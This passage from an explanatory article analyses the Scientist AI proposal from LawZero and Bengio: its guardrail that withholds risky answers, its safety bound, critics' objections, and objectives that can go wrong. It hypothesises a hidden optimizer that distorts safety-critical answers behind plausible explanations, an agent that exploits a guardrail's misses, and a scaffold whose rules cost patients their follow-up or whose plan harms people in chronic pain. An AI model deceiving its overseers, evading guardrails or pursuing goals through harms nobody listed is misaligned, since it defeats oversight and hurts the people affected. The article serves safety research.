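q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

where Q̃ is the published answer. In the theatre example this gives 60%. The bank run has three solutions, so the scaffold has to choose among 10%, 60% and 90% by criteria that the developers have written down and audited. If no number satisfies the equation, it can publish one that comes close.

This approach separates two jobs that an ordinary forecaster combines. The predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and the scaffold selects which one to make. An exaggerated forecast might have a better expected score, but that score isn't used to train the predictor, so training doesn't reward the exaggeration.

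The predictor still has to answer these hypothetical questions accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a published forecast changes the result, and adding records of them to the dataset. A model that learned from these records might still misjudge how a whole country would react to a forecast of a bank run.

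### When the scaffold withholds an answer

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail. The designers choose a harmful event H, and the scaffold compares its probability if it releases the answer with its probability if it releases nothing. The increase is

logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing))

where c is the context and logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). The scaffold counts a decrease as zero, and it withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α.

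LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to the harm. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the number would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, a log-odds increase of 3.75 in the formula, so the user would not get it.

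The comparison assumes that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice. But withholding a flood forecast could kill people, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

Training starts from a random network and stops before Q matches Pₙ exactly, so one of the many imperfect networks in between could still be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment, relative to a system that never answers, by more than a limit called A_safe. Both probabilities come from Pₙ.

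They sort networks into loss bands, groups with nearly the same value of J, and prove that at every training step

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell

Before training, some fraction of the random networks in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is a limit on how much training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band. If one network in a billion is dangerous and training makes such networks at most a thousand times as common, the bound is one in a million.

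The proof is short. The dangerous fraction in each band starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so it ends at no more than C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell. How useful this limit is depends on whether the two numbers are small.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. The predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

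The paper presents this as an illustration and points out that its theorem does not assume independence. But the tiny number comes entirely from assuming independence. A network that had failed to learn how flattery can harm a vulnerable person would probably make the same mistake in every conversation. If one network in a hundred had failed to learn this, one in a hundred could be dangerous. The paper acknowledges that its argument weakens if harmful errors follow directions in which networks with similar losses commonly differ.

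The argument about C_bad is that nothing in the training signal identifies dangerous networks, so training could favour them only by accident. This is a good reason not to expect training to select networks because they are harmful. But the argument doesn't estimate how much training might favour them by accident, and training does favour some kinds of network very strongly.

Researchers cannot calculate either number directly. They could search for dangerous predictors within a narrow loss band. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers would learn little from sampling them about the low-loss bands that matter most.

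The main claims in the argument have different standing:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if training multiplies the dangerous fraction by at most C_bad | Proved |
| The posterior treats equally likely futures alike | Proved, given the authors' model of the world |
| Confident answers that the posterior would not support become rare | Proved, if Q converges to the posterior |
| Q converges to the posterior on the questions that users ask | Assumed |
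| The prior includes a correct causal model of the world | Assumed |
| An exact posterior behind the guardrail would be safe enough | Assumed |
| Facts will be central to the best explanations of what people say | Argued to be plausible |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued to be plausible |

The assumption of an exact posterior is more demanding than it looks. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and many small increases in risk can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases accumulated, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume that this does not happen in a given deployment.

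The posterior also determines what counts as dangerous. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the predictor can satisfy the definition of safety and still cause the harm. The authors set aside the question of whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognize the hazards that matter. They also exclude cases where someone has engineered the prior or dataset to steer the answers.

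The theorem also does not cover risks from people who misuse accurate answers, mistakes that no hidden pattern connects, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. Such interactions could soon matter, since many newspapers might publish forecasts from copies of the same model.

### Criticism and replies

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier statement of the proposal, questions the distinction between predictors and agents. In the commenter's example, a model is trained to classify chess moves by quality, and the same model becomes a chess player as soon as someone uses its outputs to choose moves.

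Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even if its predictor is not, and they want the agency to be in code that people can inspect. Wiblin raised a similar worry, that anyone could ask the predictor which action would achieve a goal and then take it. Bengio answered that he plans to build agents in roughly this way.

Bengio sees the main danger in a separately trained agent that learns to find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose an agent can think of a million plans, a thousand of which are harmful and also more effective than any safe one. A guardrail that catches 99.9% of the harmful plans lets through about one, and an agent that picks the most effective approved plan will choose it. Bengio proposes using one network as both agent and guardrail, training the two together, and keeping the agent away from questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. He told Wiblin that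 the same kind of mathematics can give such an agent similar guarantees, but the 2026 safety paper does not include that result.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that the system would suffer the same alignment failures as agentic AI and that the method would fall short in both theory and practice. It also objects to the idea of an AI that can predict the world but not model itself. That objection does not apply to the 2026 design, in which the predictor explicitly models the effects of its own published answers.

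Another difficulty is that a network may contain knowledge that it does not report. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that his system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The safety paper is more cautious, allowing that a hidden optimizer in the network's weights could produce sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. It argues that such an optimizer would either show up in the explanations or cause a pattern of errors that raises the loss. This argument again relies on dangerous patterns being rare among networks with a given loss.

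Wiblin also doubted Bengio's claim that Scientist AI might turn out more capable than current models. If it would, he argued, companies would have a reason to invest in it. Bengio said that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics and were preoccupied with short-term competition.

### What LawZero has built so far

The safety paper sets requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished algorithm and reports no trained Scientist AI. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way. In September, Lu and Bengio (2026) still referred in *AI Safety* to the system's "design requirements". They would use the predictor as one supervisor, alongside independent checks, monitoring and limits on what an agent can access.

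Before the safety paper came out, Bengio told Wiblin about two kinds of planned experiments. LawZero would train small models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size. It would also fine-tune larger existing models with the new objective and data. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch. A model that started from ordinary pretraining might keep whatever it had learned from raw text.

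In LawZero's early tests, even a little fine-tuning on any data lowered most open models' scores on standard benchmarks, which Bengio attributed to earlier training on those benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new objective reduces a model's real ability. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by then. Bengio thought philanthropy and the government money he expected could pay for a proof of concept, but that a full-scale model would cost billions.

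### Whether the scaffold can have the wrong objective

The predictor has no reason to prefer a good outcome to a bad one. LawZero acknowledges this in *The Case for Scientist AI*, saying that training does not produce a sycophant, a schemer or a saint. Any preference between outcomes has to come from the criteria that people write into the scaffold.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to choose the harmful event H. They say that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that H need not be perfect for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. The choice of H determines which answers reach the public, but a poor choice does not give the predictor a goal.

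Designers can state H in ordinary language, which helps when its meaning is unclear. Suppose the predictor assigns a 20% probability to a reading of "harm" under which an answer has a 50% chance of causing harm. That reading alone adds 10 percentage points to the estimated risk, which may be enough to block the answer. Using ordinary language does not help if the designers forgot to mention a harm.

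A veto limits the damage from such an omission, because the scaffold lets some harmful answers through but doesn't select for them. The criteria have more influence when they are used to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. In the bank run, a rule that selects the least harmful forecast gives 10%. In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that disregards consequences and selects the least committal forecast about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the rule gives 60%, and six banks in ten fail. If publishing a forecast could make either of two candidates win an election, any rule for choosing which forecast to publish would also choose the winner.

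Even a rule based purely on accuracy can go wrong. In the hospital example, patients got follow-up if the forecast was 30% or more, and 20% of them returned. After a lower forecast, 40% returned, so no forecast could come true. If the scaffold publishes the whole percentage closest to the return rate it would lead to, it chooses 30%, which misses by 10 points, and every patient gets follow-up. If the hospital then improves its care so that only 15% return after follow-up, a forecast of 30% would miss by 15 points, while 29% would miss by 11. The scaffold would switch to 29%, and patients would lose their follow-up because it had become more effective.

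The developers would have written that rule, so the scaffold would have a misspecified objective even though the predictor answered every question correctly. They could at least read the rule and change it without retraining the model, which is much harder with a goal hidden in a network's weights.

The risk is greatest when the scaffold searches for plans. Suppose a clinic asks the scaffold to shorten a waiting list and lists deaths and injuries as harms. The scaffold could propose a booking form so tedious that people in chronic pain give up. The predictor would correctly predict that the plan shortens the waiting list and causes few deaths or injuries. Training the guardrail better would not help, because its predictions about the listed harms are already correct.
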